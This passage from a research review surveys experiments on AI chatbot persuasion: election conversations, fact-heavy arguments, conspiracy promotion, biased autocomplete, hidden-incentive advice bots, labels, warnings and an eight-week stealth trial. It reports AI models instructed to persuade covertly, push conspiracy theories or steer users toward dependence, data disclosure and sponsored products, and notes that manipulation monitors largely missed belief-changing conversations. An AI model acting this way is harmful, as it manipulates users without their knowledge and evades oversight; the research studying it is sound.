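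People's opinions of famous politicians moved less. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had Americans chat with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US presidential election. The 2,306 participants knew it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the average shift at 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale running from one candidate to the other. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Harris after about six minutes with the pro-Harris AI, as Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by around ten points, according to Particle News' *Peer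 reviewed studies find AI chatbots sway voters more than campaign ads*.

Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election took place that day. The table compares people who talked to a candidate's AI with people who talked to the rival's.

| Election | Candidate | Difference in share intending to vote for the candidate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris | 3.1 |
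| United States | Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada | Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland | Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland | Nawrocki | 6.3 |

Because the two AIs argued for opposite sides, each accounts for only part of the difference. In Canada, for example, the share intending to vote for Mark Carney rose by 5.0 percentage points among people who talked to the pro-Carney AI.

People probably move further on questions they have heard less about. Lin and colleagues also ran a Massachusetts experiment on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and Vargiu and Nai report effects there of more than ten points. The voters were Americans in the same election season, but few of them can have spent years defending a view on psychedelics. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because Canadians and Poles presumably knew their leading candidates too.

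Vargiu and Nai contrast the American result with political advertising, which they say realistically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. But Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found that a chatbot was, on average, no more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, they randomly assigned 5,267 people to the chatbot, the video or a placebo. The topics were immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage.

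### Why facts matter so much

In *Levers*, a conversation with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word persuasive message by the same model, or about 10 points compared with 7.

A conversation can include more facts, which seem to be the main source of AI's persuasive power. The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, while those told only to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3. Appeals to the person's moral values did worse than this basic instruction, and so did deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the other person's views. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

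AI is less persuasive when it is told not to use facts. When Lin and colleagues gave the AI this instruction in their Canadian experiment, the increase in intended votes for Pierre Poilievre fell from 7.2 to 2.5 percentage points. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature at a time in conversations where an AI argued against a conspiracy theory that the participant believed. The conversations worked about as well when participants knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, when the conversation was a debate, and when the AI's replies were half as long. Only an instruction to persuade without evidence or arguments weakened the effect substantially.

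The result with shorter replies suggests that a few facts can be enough if they address a person's own reasons. In the same experiments, a single message tailored to those reasons worked about as well as a whole conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also did not find interactive messages clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *Levers* is much larger and covers far more issues, so its finding that conversation helps is probably right for ordinary political questions. But for someone who has already explained why she believes a theory, one reply that addresses her reasons may have most of the effect of a whole conversation.

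Giving the AI personal data about participants added little to its persuasive effect. In some conversations in *Levers*, the AI was given the participant's initial rating and her reasons for it, and in others it was also given her age, gender, party and similar details. The information raised the effect by an average of 0.4 points, and by less than one point with every method. But even without it, the AI could respond to whatever the participant wrote, so these results don't show that the AI's ability to adapt is unimportant.

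A model's size also mattered less than its training. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also used a second model to select the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn from a model small enough to run on a laptop. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 to 9 points, level with one of the GPT-4o versions. A small organisation could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without access to the leading companies' models.

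The persuasive power of facts in these conversations looks like another case of selection neglect, since a model that can find 25 facts in favour of a policy can probably find 25 against it. Voters moved toward whichever candidate the AI favoured, even though they knew it was taking sides. Some of the facts will have been new and relevant, so part of this movement may have been reasonable. However, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found that a chatbot persuades people less when they perceive it as politically biased, which suggests that they discount some of what it says.

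### AI compared with expert persuaders

If persuasion depends on facts, AI has an advantage over people in written conversation because it can produce facts much faster. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were writing to a human. The human persuaders included elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. These debaters chose the policy issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

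| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, review their old conversations and see what the AI would have written in their place. They then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but did not become significantly more persuasive. None of the 275 people in the main comparison had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

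The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Under these limits, the AI's checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and participants' ratings of how much they had learned fell more than their ratings of how well the AI understood them. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words.

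The experiment can't show exactly why the number of claims matters. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Reply speed could contribute separately, because someone who waits 90 seconds for a short reply has time to think of objections. Typing also suits a chatbot better than a canvasser used to meeting people in person, so the results may not extend to spoken persuasion. They also may not extend to persuaders people already know and trust.

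### How much remains after months

Lin and colleagues report that slightly more than a third of the shift in American candidate preference remained after a little over a month, close to the 36% to 42% in *Levers*. Their estimate is weaker than it looks because it measures how much of each person's change immediately after the conversation remained at the follow-up. This would include someone who changed her answer only because the survey had made her think about the election. Directly comparing the groups that had talked to the pro-Harris and pro-Trump AIs gave an estimate of 26%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Lin and colleagues argue, with simulations, that the direct comparison has too little statistical power to detect an effect that has partly faded.

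In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues invited everyone from their experiments to a follow-up survey, which they had not preregistered. On policy issues, 2,782 people responded, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), roughly 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The AI kept a small lead of 1.5 points, and there was no sign that the changes it produced faded faster than those produced by people.

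These follow-ups help to choose between the patterns of decay discussed earlier. The effect seems to fade quickly at first and then slowly, since 40% of it remained after one month and 14% after ten, a loss of only about 3% a week in between. If it had shrunk by a fifth every week, as the one-month results alone might suggest, practically nothing would have remained after ten months. If 40% of it were permanent, the later survey should have found about 5 points instead of 1.9.

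At those rates, a one-point push every week would add up to about 14 points after a year. In the earlier model, the shift was 5 points with fast decay and 18.6 with slow decay. The new figure is rough because it combines different experiments, and given the interval around the later result, the shift could be anywhere from about 9 to 18 points. The figure also depends on the fiftieth conversation working as well as the first, which an experiment with one conversation can't test. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list repeated conversations as a priority for future research.

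### Persuasion toward false beliefs

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether the importance of facts gives the truth an advantage. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to an AI instructed to argue for or against it. Fact-checks in the first three of the four experiments rated 91% of the theories false. The table shows the change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

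| AI model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Models that were not told to be accurate raised belief about as much as they lowered it. However, very large changes were more common in the direction of the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation had not mentioned also rose or fell somewhat, whereas Coppock and Green's newspaper opinion pieces had no such spillover. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a conversation can affect how ready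 a person is to believe in conspiracies in general.

The accuracy instruction cut the increase in belief by about two-thirds and left the effect of arguing against theories almost unchanged. It worked partly because the model did not argue for the theory in 15% of the conversations where it was told to, and often ended up arguing against the theory once it began to list accurate facts. When it did argue for the theory, it was only 64% as effective as standard GPT-4o without the instruction. GPT-5.2 behaved similarly without any such instruction. It mostly argued against the theories it was told to promote, and lowered belief in them by 14 points.

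When the model was instructed to be accurate, only 6% of its claims in favour of conspiracy theories were clearly false, but belief still rose by nearly 5 points. The model could still mislead people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context, as the news assistant does. An accuracy rule for chatbots would therefore reduce the problem of one-sided information but not solve it.

*Levers* also found that persuasion and accuracy can conflict. Fact-checks rated 81% of all the AI's claims as accurate, but telling the newer version of GPT-4o to use facts lowered its rate from 78% to 62%. The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, not a source of extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Participants are poor at noticing false claims. In the comparison with experts,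 people's sense that their partner had lied barely correlated with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

Corrections worked well under favourable conditions. After the conversations with the GPT-4o model without safeguards, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told people that the AI had misled them, and had it rebut each of its false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, ending about 6 points lower than before the conversation. But the correction came immediately and addressed exactly what the person had just heard. The woman with the news assistant would get no such correction, and one would be harder to write because everything the assistant told her was true.

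### Challenging a view and reinforcing it

In most of these experiments, the AI moved people more when it challenged their view than when it agreed with them. This was true on average in *Levers*. In the American election experiment, people who already favoured the AI's candidate became only slightly more favourable. The scale explains part of the difference, because someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can rise by only 5 points, however much more certain she becomes.

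Reinforcing people's existing views may have more influence on whether they act. Lin and colleagues found that the pro-Trump AI raised Trump supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 2.6 points, and the pro-Harris AI raised Harris supporters' by 2.4. Neither AI significantly changed how likely the other side's supporters were to vote. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with petitions. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the increase in signatures came mainly from people who already had. After checking, the researchers concluded that the limits of the scale could not explain this result.

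The conspiracy experiments provide a more even comparison because participants started near the middle of the scale. Participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the AI that argued for the theory took their side to some extent. In the first two experiments, people rated this AI as more collaborative and informative than the one that argued against the theory, and equally unbiased. Across all four experiments, however, the AI that argued against the theory received slightly higher overall ratings, counting only conversations where the model followed its instructions, so users do not necessarily dislike a chatbot that challenges them.

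None of these experiments tests what happens when an AI agrees with a committed believer day after day. Such an AI might hardly change her average rating but keep her from drifting back toward the middle, as Fox apparently did for its regular viewers. An experiment that measured only changes in her views would then miss most of the AI's influence.

### Survey answers and actions

Rating an opinion on a scale takes little effort, so a change in ratings might never affect what people do. The petition experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues covered causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if people went to a separate website, gave their name and email address, and agreed to receive messages from the organisation. A conversation of about seven minutes increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with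 a conversation on a neutral topic.

The conversations that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the least effective of eight for getting people to sign. It still raised the signing rate by 16 percentage points, compared with 24 for a mixture of all the strategies. Across conditions, the correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing was close to zero in both experiments, but with only 15 and 8 conditions, these results can't exclude a moderate relationship. They are still a reason not to assume that whatever shifts opinions most in *Levers* would also shift the most votes.

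AI also affected how people spent small sums. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave people £1 and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. When the researchers offered people a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. In a shopping experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people could take a dollar instead of the book they had chosen. Those an AI had steered toward particular books valued their choices at least as much as people who had chosen without persuasion.

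People were more careful about acting publicly on false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory and say how likely they would be to post it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points. After an AI argued for the theory, that share rose by at most 9 points, depending on the model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. The difference may be because sharing a conspiracy theory can damage a person's reputation. Ballots are secret, so people might not be as cautious when voting.

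### Paid attention

All these experiments paid their participants. In *Levers*, people could stop after two exchanges and still receive their fee, so their average of seven exchanges suggests some interest. But they had already set time aside for a survey, and the expert comparison took even more patience, since a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. In ordinary use, few people may choose to spend that long arguing about housing policy with a chatbot. They also hear the other side and can close the window when they get annoyed.

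The results therefore mainly show the effect on someone who listens, and are weak evidence of how many people would. Arguments that reach people during ordinary use of an AI partly avoid the problem of getting them to listen, although Kalla's eight-week stealth trial found that such arguments had little effect. People's existing relationship with AI may also matter. In the conspiracy experiments, those who trusted AI more shifted their beliefs further in whichever direction it argued, whereas frequent users of AI shifted less. Political identity, religiosity and age were not reliably related to the size of the shift.

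## Experiments on AI influence that users may not notice, and tests of warnings

In most of the AI experiments described so far, participants could tell that the AI was arguing for something. An everyday assistant may give no sign that it is. Its user may fail to notice that the answers lean to one side, that someone has set the AI up to persuade her, or that her own view has moved. She can miss one of these without missing the others. A subscriber to a party newspaper, for example, knows that it leans, and why, but may not notice how far her opinions have drifted in a year. A chatbot may also lean without anyone having intended it, in which case there is no intent for the user to notice. Because "unaware" can refer to any of these, how much a claim that people were unaware shows depends on the questions the researchers asked.

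### Writing with a biased assistant

Email programs and word processors now suggest how to finish a sentence. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such suggestions change writers' opinions as well as their text. More than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people whose assistant favoured one side took that side in their paragraphs twice as often as people who wrote without AI. They were also more likely to say they held the assistant's opinion.

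Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. As one group typed, GPT-3.5 suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which the writers could accept by pressing tab. A control group wrote without help, and a third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing. The survey afterwards also asked about unrelated topics to hide the experiment's purpose.

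People who wrote with the biased suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than the control group. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list, which gave the same arguments, so information alone doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. But the list group saw the arguments before writing, and the suggestion group saw them while choosing what to write next, so the difference may come from timing or attention as much as from writing with an AI.

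About 30% of the people who saw suggestions never accepted one, and their attitudes shifted too. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison because people chose for themselves whether to accept suggestions. But it suggests that the AI can influence even people who type every word themselves, perhaps by affecting which considerations they see as they write.

In the second experiment, researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote, to measure how far each person's opinions moved. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking, and GPT-4 leaned left or right depending on the topic. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a participant typing "In my view" and the AI continuing that the death penalty should be illegal because the Eighth Amendment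 prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. Attitudes again moved towards the AI's side, while the control group's did not.

These experiments asked participants whether the AI was biased and whether their own views had changed. Roughly three-quarters of those who got suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and Dolan reports that most rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced their thinking or their arguments. Some of them were presumably right, since the average shift was half a point and many people may not have changed their views at all. Someone who has just come to agree with the AI may also sincerely find its suggestions balanced. Even so, a biased tool changed the average opinion of people who mostly saw nothing wrong with it, which is the clearest evidence so far that AI influence can go unnoticed.

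Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the mechanism, and gave three possible explanations. Someone who has written in favour of testing may adjust her opinion to avoid contradicting herself. She may infer her opinion from the finished text. Or the arguments for testing may come to mind more easily when she takes the survey. In that last case the effect might fade within hours, but it could last longer if she now sees herself as a supporter of testing. The experiments measured only short-term effects, so they don't show whether the change lasts.

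### Summaries that nobody designed to persuade

Researchers had instructed the writing assistants to favor one side. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested a model's default slant. They had 1,912 Americans read summaries of two events: the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work, and the student protests of 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Each person read either Wikipedia's summaries or one of three versions by GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers asked the model only to write as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they gave it liberal or conservative opinions to write from. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Readers then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate.

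| Summaries | Average opinion (1 = extremely conservative, 5 = extremely liberal) | Difference from Wikipedia (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries moved opinion half as far as the deliberately liberal ones, although nobody had asked for a liberal account. The difference is a tenth of a point, and it is not robust. When Shu and colleagues analysed liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, the default summaries had no significant effect in any group. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis found moderate evidence that there was no effect rather than an undetected one. The liberalframing affected all three groups. The conservative framing had a clear effect only on conservatives, perhaps because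 the instruction conflicted with the model's own tendency and produced a less convincing text.

Wikipedia also has its own emphasis, so the experiment shows that the two accounts differ in their effects but not which one is slanted. However, Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o framed many similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots, in a liberal way even with a plainer instruction. Other models may lean differently or hardly at all.

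The study measured opinions but did not report whether readers noticed the framing. The lean came from training, so there was no persuasive aim to notice. This limits what disclosure can do, because a company can't tell users about a lean it hasn't found. Requiring accuracy would not help either when every sentence is already accurate, although it made models much worse at promoting conspiracy theories.

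### Advice with a hidden incentive

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o for practical advice on matters such as money, health or relationships. Some versions of the AI had a hidden harmful incentive, such as making users emotionally dependent on it, extracting personal details or steering users towards sponsored products. Others had a hidden "prosocial" incentive, such as encouraging users to seek support from people they know. Before and after a conversation of five to ten exchanges, participants rated how much they believed a related statement, such as "AI can provide emotional support", from 0 to 100.

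| Hidden incentive | Shift towards the incentive, generic AI | Shift towards the incentive, AI given a personal profile |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.7 points | 10.4 points |
| Prosocial | −2.8 points | −0.4 points |

In the control groups, where the AI had no hidden incentive, beliefs moved by an average of 1.4 points. The profile of the person's values, personality and circumstances made no significant difference. Personal data also added little in the large experiments on open persuasion.

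Shen and colleagues point out that the prosocial AI mostly recommended what people already believed, which left little room for movement, so the results don't show that bad advice is more persuasive than good advice. The shift of about ten points is still notable because it came from conversations in which people were looking for help with everyday problems, not a debate. Shen and colleagues cite a related experiment by Sahand Sabour and others, in which AIs with hidden objectives moved people towards harmful options in financial and emotional decisions. A hidden objective alone worked almost as well as one combined with explicit psychological tactics.

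Participants gave all their ratings immediately before and after a single conversation, so nobody knows whether the shifts lasted until the next day. A repeat with Gemini 2.5 Flash found changes of similar size overall, but it had only 115 people for six conditions, too few to confirm that the harmful incentives worked in the same way.

Shen and colleagues assessed awareness after the conversation by asking participants to rate how manipulative the AI had been and describe whether their view had shifted. But the question about manipulation defined it as having a hidden incentive, which may have suggested the idea to participants, and the consent form had mentioned that some content might be mildly persuasive. The study's four main questions concerned the size of the shift, so its central result is that hidden steering can work, whether or not people suspect it.

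Software might detect influence that users miss. Shen and colleagues tested several published methods for detecting deception and manipulation on all the conversations, but the scores hardly predicted how far people's beliefs moved. The best of them, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated at only 0.14 with the size of the change. Language models that read a conversation and predicted the person's new rating did better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. A monitor that checks for manipulative wording may therefore miss a conversation that changes someone's mind.

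### Whether a five-minute chat changed moral values

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger claim in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They report that short conversations in their experiment changed people's "core moral values" for at least two weeks without their knowledge. If this were right, it would overturn much of the evidence that adults' values are stable.

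The 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, were 23 years old on average. Each read eight descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly or a teacher hitting a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler, and rated how immoral each was on a scale from 1 to 9. After four of these ratings, they discussed the case for five minutes with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change the rating. After the other four, they chatted with a neutral bot about something harmless, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated each case again straight after the chat, and 47 of them rated the cases a third time 14 to 16 days later.

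The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot chose a side at random. All 47 people had at least one conversation in which it argued for leniency, and 26 also had one in which it argued for strictness.

| Average immorality rating | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
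| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

#### Regression to the mean

Ratings like these would move in the chatbot's direction even if it had no influence. Suppose a student would give the teacher with the ruler a 6 on most days, but gives an 8 today because she has just argued with one of her own teachers. Two weeks later, she will probably give a rating closer to 6. Unusually high or low first ratings tend to be followed by more typical ones, a pattern called regression to the mean. The chatbot always argued for lowering high ratings and raising low ones, so it pushed them in the direction they would tend to move anyway.

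The expected size of this drift depends on how strongly people's answers on the two dates correlate:

expected later rating = average + correlation × (first rating − average)

If the average rating is 5.5, roughly that of the neutral-chat cases, and the correlation over two weeks is 0.65, a group that starts at 7.5 should end at 5.5 + 0.65 × 2.0 = 6.8. Teng and colleagues found the same figure after the chatbot had argued for leniency. The rise from 3.2 to 4.7 is harder to explain this way because it would need a correlation of only about 0.35. This rough calculation shows that ordinary inconsistency in ratings could produce much of the apparent lasting effect.

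The nearly flat average in the neutral condition does not rule out regression to the mean. That condition mixed high and low first ratings, so the falls and rises would largely cancel out. Teng and colleagues' overall "persuasion index" has the same weakness. For the persuaded cases, it counts movement in the chatbot's direction, which regression inflates, but for the neutral cases it counts plain rises and falls.

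Teng and colleagues noticed the problem and ran a fairer check by splitting the neutral cases into those that started above 5 and those that started below. Ratings changed significantly more during the five-minute persuasive chats than in the matching neutral cases (p = 0.045 for leniency and 0.008 for strictness), so the chatbot probably did change people's immediate answers. It is less clear that persuasion caused the change, because the neutral chats didn't discuss the case. Discussing the manager and his relative with an impartial partner might also have led people to moderate an extreme rating.

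For the following two weeks, the check counts against the conclusion Teng and colleagues draw from it, that persuasion persisted independently of regression to the mean. Among cases that started above 5, ratings of the neutral ones fell significantly, while ratings of those the chatbot had argued down stayed where they were. If the neutral ratings were falling towards the persuaded ones, the gap between them was closing. A test of persistence would compare the change from the first rating to the last in both sets of cases, which Teng and colleagues do not report. Their claim that the effect grew stronger over time also has little support, because none of the differences between the second and third ratings of the persuaded cases was statistically significant.

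#### Awareness and values

Participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer that people did not notice the attempt to influence them. However, people can like a chatbot and find it convincing while knowing that it is trying to influence them. It is also unclear what "convincing" means for a chat about cats. The researchers did not ask participants whether the chatbot favoured one side, whether it had an aim or whether they thought their own ratings had changed, so the study provides almost no evidence on any of these points. Participants may well have been unaware, since the chatbot had instructions never to reveal its direction and to work mainly through questions.

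The weakest step is inferring a change in values from a change in ratings. Teng and colleagues chose these eight cases because people in a pilot study had rated them moderately immoral, which left room for ratings to move in either direction. The pilot participants' average confidence in their ratings was only between 3.6 and 5.5 out of 9. A student who raises her rating of the manager from 4 to 6 may only have learned to consider the colleagues he passed over, without changing her values.

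If her standard of fairness had changed, her judgements of cases she never discussed should have changed too. Three of the eight cases involve favouritism: the manager, a judge who tries a friend, and a footballer who passes only to his friends. The researchers could have checked whether arguing about one of these also changed people's judgements of the other two. Even different judgements of the same case did not change together. People also rated how much punishment each offender deserved, and the small overall effect on these ratings had disappeared after two weeks.

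### AI labels

The European Union's AI Act and several American bills call for labels on AI-generated content. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some readers were told that an expert AI model had written it, others were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

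The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), so at best it removed less than a fifth of the effect. The label had little effect even though nearly 95% of those who saw it believed it. It also did not change how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it. Older people reacted somewhat worse to the AI label than to the human one. The label called the model an "expert", which may have made it more credible, so a simple notice that a text is AI-generated might reduce persuasion slightly more.

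Other research finds that labels do affect how people judge a text. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that labels lowered accuracy ratings but had limited effects beyond that. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI instead of a human. These results are compatible with Gallegos and colleagues' findings, because a reader can give an argument a lower rating and still be persuaded by it.

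### Warnings that failed and one that worked

Unlike a label, a warning tells people to be on their guard. In the second writing experiment, some participants learned before they wrote that the assistant was biased, and others learned it immediately afterwards. Neither group's attitudes shifted any less than those of participants who weren't told. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American for its article *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

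By contrast, a short warning did help in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), which reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. In one, GPT-4.1 tried to change people's views on building denser housing, and in the other, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions. Before the conversation, some participants read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models "may present information in a biased or selective way".

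The warning reduced attitude change by 48% (interval 37% to 59%) when percentage reductions were averaged across topics and conditions. In points, the average reduction was 2.1 on a 100-point scale, only about a quarter of the 8.4-point average change among people who got no warning. The warning helped by either measure, but the size of the benefit is less certain than the first interval suggests.

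The 8.4 points also include some regression to the mean, because the AI argued against each person's first answer unless it was near the middle. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge this, and note that it does not bias the comparison between people who were randomly given a warning and people who weren't. Since a warning can't prevent regression to the mean, it may have removed a larger share of the real persuasion than the percentages indicate. But people who have just read about manipulation may be reluctant to admit that a chatbot changed their minds, which would make the warning look more effective than it was. In the housing experiment, only one of the five outcome questions was a choice between two charities for a $100 donation.

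| Protection | What people were doing | What they learned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label | Reading a message | An AI wrote it | No detectable reduction |
| Warning or debrief | Writing with autocomplete | The assistant is biased | No detectable reduction |
| Advance notice in *Just the Facts* | Discussing a conspiracy theory they believed | The AI will try to change your mind | Nearly full effect |
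| AI literacy warning | Discussing politics | AI can have motives and select its evidence | Reduced by about half |

The content of the warning probably explains part of the difference. A label identifies the author but doesn't show readers what the author left out. The literacy warning alerted people that the AI might emphasise one side, which resembles the hint in Enke's experiment that directed people's attention to the missing numbers. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, some participants also learned exactly which position the AI would argue for. This had no detectable benefit, so people may not need to know an AI's particular aim to resist it.

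The warning's content can't explain why it failed for autocomplete, at least if it stated plainly that the suggestions were biased, so the task may matter more. In a conversation, a user can separate the AI's claims from her own thoughts and discount them as coming from an interested party. With autocomplete, she works the suggestions into her own essay, and afterwards she may no longer see them as someone else's claims. Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings would need to appear next to each biased suggestion as the person writes. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a partial benefit from the warning, since it divided 1,097 people among four topics and several groups.

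Another disadvantage of the debrief was that people learned the tool was biased but not what was wrong with its arguments. They had to work out for themselves which of their opinions to revise, and by how much. More specific corrections, which rebutted each false claim, worked well after conversations promoting conspiracy theories.

Advance notice may have made little difference in the conspiracy conversations because the AI had strong evidence. Someone who expects a one-sided case can still check whether it answers her reasons for believing the theory. Political questions usually have respectable arguments on both sides, so it makes more sense to hold off on changing one's mind after hearing only one side. Orchinik and Rand suggest that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs, and they did not test whether their warning also makes people resist accurate and useful information. General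 trust in AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100 (interval −2.3 to 0.7), which suggests that the warning did not simply turn people against AI.

A direct test would give the same warning to people who write with a biased assistant and to people who argue with one. It would also need to last longer than Orchinik and Rand's study, in which participants read the warning just before a single conversation and answered the final questions just after it. People who see the same notice above their assistant every day may stop reading it within a week.

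## Experiments in which people use an AI for weeks

The AI experiments described so far measured the effect of a single conversation or piece of writing, whereas the woman consults her assistant every morning for a year. In a few newer trials, people used a chatbot repeatedly for three to eight weeks, and one of them tested gradual political persuasion directly.

### The eight-week stealth trial

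In November 2026, Kalla published a preregistered field experiment that had randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot that argued against each user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without disclosing that it was doing so. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group also used an unmodified chatbot, and then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

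Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single overt conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as far. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effect was 1 percentage point for stealth persuasion and 21 for the overt conversation.

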